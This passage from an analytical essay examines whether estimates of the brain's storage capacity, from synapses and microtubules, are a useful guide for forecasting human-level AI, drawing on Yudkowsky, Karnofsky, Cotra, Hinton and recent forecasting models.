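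These figures are for operations rather than stored bits. For storage, *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* gives figures of at least 22 possible states per tubulin and at least 10¹⁹ tubulins in the brain. If all states are equally likely, that would be about 5.6 million terabytes, some 40,000 times the total for synapses with 26 levels (own calculation).

The operation count depends heavily on how someone defines an operation. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk in which Hameroff gave a figure of 10²⁵, objected that the brain has no basic unit of operation. Even among computers, one machine may need thousands of steps for a task that another does in one.

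Tim Dettmers (2015) reached a similar conclusion without relying on microtubules. He argued that the processing inside a neuron is very similar to that of a convolutional network, a type of neural network often used for images. He used this comparison to estimate the brain's computing power, and argued from the estimate that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. His argument is also about computation, so evidence of more storage inside neurons would not directly strengthen it.

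If neurons do hold far more information than their synapses, then people achieve the same abilities with more storage than we thought. This could mean that the abilities are harder to reproduce, or that the brain gets less out of each bit, and we couldn't tell which from the amount of storage alone.

Hameroff's best evidence that the inside of a cell matters for behaviour is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims, finds food and mates, and learns without synapses. He told AI researchers to simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain. But the paramecium's abilities don't show that human reading or arithmetic relies on the same machinery inside cells. Some of the information in microtubules may also be useful only to a cell. According to *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, the protein tau attaches at particular sites on microtubules and directs the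 molecules that carry cargo along them, a task a computer doesn't have.

Hidden storage would matter more if it supported an ability that machines still lacked and could not gain with fewer resources. Yudkowsky thinks it quite possible that slow changes inside neurons, such as those behind long-term potentiation, matter more to the brain's computation than forecasters assumed, but he finds it far less plausible that a machine would have to reproduce every neurotransmitter molecule. Neither possibility would mean that machines need at least as much storage as the brain.

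### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's essay is a series of imagined conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at the same time. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI didn't.

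Yudkowsky argues that brain-based forecasts fail because forecasters don't know how much computing power human-level AI will need at the time people try to build it. That amount depends on how much people know about building minds, and the arrival date depends on when enough computing power is available for that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they can't graph the growth of knowledge or its effect on the amount needed. A brain shows how much computing power evolution needed with its own methods, which is a different quantity from the amount human designers would need.

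He illustrates this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to appear when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either produces intelligence.

The objection is even stronger for storage, because disks that could hold as much as a brain were already cheap in 2015. If human-level AI depended only on matching the brain's storage, it would have arrived by then.

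Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the foundation that commissioned Cotra's 2020 report, Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the method in Cotra's calculation, which is to train one enormous model through brute trial and error. But he argues that if the method would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time companies can afford it, because someone will use either that method or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper bound on the date, since the method might fail or need training data that nobody can supply.

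This version of the argument assumes that brute force works, though not that machines must resemble brains. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work, and suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender.

Karnofsky's view on this point has held up better so far. Astral Codex Ten reports that as of 2026 AI had improved mainly through more computation, with no change of method large enough to break the trend. Yudkowsky was closer on timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, while Yudkowsky expected it sooner and had made a half-serious bet on 2030 at even odds.

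Kimi K3's design also supports Yudkowsky's broader point. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a type he used as an example of how methods could change, though he didn't expect it to succeed. This design is why Kimi K3 performs far less arithmetic per stored parameter than Cotra assumed. A forecaster who inferred a model's computation from its storage, or the reverse, would have made a large error.

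Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* uses the calculation to limit both how early and how late AI might come. He gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and had little sympathy for estimates of the chance by 2036 that were below 10% or above 50%. The brain's example can't justify the early limit, because showing that an amount is enough doesn't show that less would fail. Karnofsky supported that limit with other reasons, including the time developers might need to assemble training data and the cost of training on long tasks. The early limit now looks too cautious, because Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

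Karnofsky also answered the energy comparison, saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines showed insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power, and if no better measure were available. The same conditions can be used to judge storage. Larger models store more, but quantization shrinks a model's file with little loss of measured accuracy, so file size is a poor guide to ability. Computation is a better measure because it tracks progress more closely and costs far more than storage.

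Commenters on Karnofsky's reply disagreed about something more basic, how closely AI research resembles evolution. One argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence so differently that we can learn little about one search from the resources used in the other. Another answered that the two are related, because researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain. That is a fair reason to expect some resemblance, but engineers can borrow the idea of a network of adjustable connections without storing the same number of bits in each connection as the brain does.

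The count of 26 levels per synapse makes little difference to Karnofsky's upper bound. Cotra's central model could already hold about 2.5 bits per synapse. Raising that to 4.7 bits, the capacity of 26 levels, would move the bound by about six months if training computation grows 10.7-fold a year and the amount needed rises with the square of model size (own calculation).

### Hinton's inference from small models

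In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton said that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more than any person. He concluded that they probably had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he said that they had a hundredth of the brain's storage capacity but thousands of times a person's common-sense knowledge.

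Taken literally, this means a connection in the model holds at least 100,000 times as much knowledge as one in the brain. The behavioural estimates give a similar figure. Landauer's lifetime total comes to about 0.00001 bits per synapse, while a language model can store 2 bits of fact per parameter (own calculation). But 2 bits is the maximum, and a model may store less. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro that stored only what is in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks would hold at most about 400 times as much per connection as a person (own calculation).

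Much of the remaining gap could come from what each learner has had the chance to read, since nobody can recall a fact they never encountered. A person has about 100,000 synapses for every second of a 70-year life (own calculation), so a brain has little need to store facts compactly. Language models, by contrast, are trained on far more text than they have room to memorise. A learning method suited to one of these situations may do badly in the other.

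Hinton's account of how models pool experience makes the same difficulty worse. Copies of a model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by exchanging parameters. Hinton estimates that they can do this at trillions of bits per second, while people share hundreds of bits per second by talking. This advantage lets a model learn from more material, but it doesn't explain how the model fits more into each connection.

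The comparison also leaves out most of what a brain learns. Memory researcher Paul Reber told Scientific American that a brain's information includes how to speak, move and feel, much of it outside awareness. The synapses that store these skills don't help a person answer general knowledge questions.

A fairer test of how well each packs information would compare usable capacities. At 2 bits per parameter and 0.1 usable bits per synapse, the model stores 20 times as much per unit, or 2 to 200 times as much if the brain's figure is between 0.01 and 1 (own calculation). Even this advantage depends on favourable training, and could vanish if most of the training text were useless, as it was in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Hinton may well be right that models pack information better, but the difference in knowledge is weak evidence for it.

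No one knows what method the brain uses to learn. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said he had spent his life on the question and still did not know how a brain finds out whether to strengthen or weaken a connection.

If Hinton is right, a machine could hold a brain's usable information in fewer connections than the brain uses. At 2 bits per parameter, it would need one parameter for every 20 synapses (own calculation). That would be a reason not to assume that a model needs as many parameters as the brain has synapses, though it would still have to store the same number of bits.

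### Slow learning and unfilled storage

Reber doubts that storage capacity limits human memory. He says people forget because the brain stores information more slowly than it experiences the world. Landauer's low estimate of lifetime learning supports this view. Even if people learned 1,000 times as much as Landauer estimated, they would need about 570 years to fill 3 terabytes (own calculation).

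The capacity of a brain that never fills its storage is a poor guide to how much storage a machine needs. But the unfilled capacity may still be useful. In Benna and Fusi's models, adding synapses makes memories last longer, and spare capacity could also keep new memories from disturbing old ones. So Reber's objection doesn't show that a person could manage with a tiny fraction of their synapses.

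Computers don't share the human limit on how fast information can be taken in, since they can copy a terabyte in hours, but AI systems have difficulty learning from what they receive. Language models need many exposures to a fact to store it efficiently, and their parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. An AI agent that works out how a company's accounts are organised can keep this in the text it is currently processing or in written notes, but it does not become a better accountant the way a new employee would.

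One commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that a lack of suitable training data and practice environments could limit AI more than a lack of computation. Another replied that developers could avoid the problem by building a system that needs as little data as a person. The first commenter objected that people learn quickly only because evolution has already prepared their brains, and that reproducing this preparation might itself take a lot of data. If AI lacks the ability to learn from few examples, it needs a better learning method, which adding storage to present models would not provide.

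Storage could still matter to such a method, because fast learning tends to use it inefficiently. In the networks that Dubreuil and colleagues analysed, memories stored after a single exposure needed about six times as many synapses per bit as memories built up by repetition. An AI system that learned on the job might likewise need more parameters for each thing it learned. But that requirement would depend on the system's own learning rule, so nobody could infer it from the number of levels in a rat's synapses.

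### What AI systems do with less storage than a brain

Kimi K3, stored in a 1.56-terabyte file, scores high on graduate-level science questions. This shows that 1.56 terabytes is enough for that task, just as the brain shows that its own storage is enough for human-level intelligence. The brain's raw capacity is far larger than that file, even if synapses are binary.

Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that AI agents were close to completing tasks that take a person a day, and by late 2026 they often finished software tasks of a day or more. The leading closed models may be larger than K3, so their success can't show how little storage such work needs. But Astral Codex Ten links a jump around 2024 in the length of tasks agents could complete to test-time compute, which means the model does more computation before it answers but needs no additional parameters.

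These results show that the tasks K3 can do don't require the brain's raw capacity. They may still require its usable capacity, because a model of K3's size may already store as much as a brain does on the lower estimates. For abilities that no machine has yet matched, such as running a research programme for years without human help, the brain is the only system known to have enough storage. If a model fails at such work, the cause may be its size, but it may also be its training, its data or its inability to keep learning.

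### What current forecasts use

Forecasters can now measure AI progress directly, so they no longer have to guess how it relates to the brain. Astral Codex Ten reports growth figures that combine how much companies will spend, how quickly computation gets cheaper, how long training runs last and how much algorithms improve. Other forecasts rely on the length of tasks agents can complete, or on how much AI already speeds up research.

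| Forecast | Main inputs | Brain quantity used |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | computation needed, spending, price of computation, algorithms | computation |
| Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch's figures, 2025 | the same, plus length of training runs and AI speeding up its own development | computation |
| Cotra, March 2026 | length of software tasks that agents can complete | none |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | how much AI already speeds up AI research | none |
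| LEAP, reported in 2026 | judgements of a panel of experts | none specified |

Brain storage is not a stated input to any of these forecasts. It could affect Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts only indirectly, by changing how precise the arithmetic must be to do what a brain does.

Forecasts based on task length depend on an uncertain threshold too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months before it could start improving itself in earnest. Forecasters can revise that guess as agents take on longer tasks and show how much they contribute to research, which forecasters couldn't learn from counting synapse sizes.
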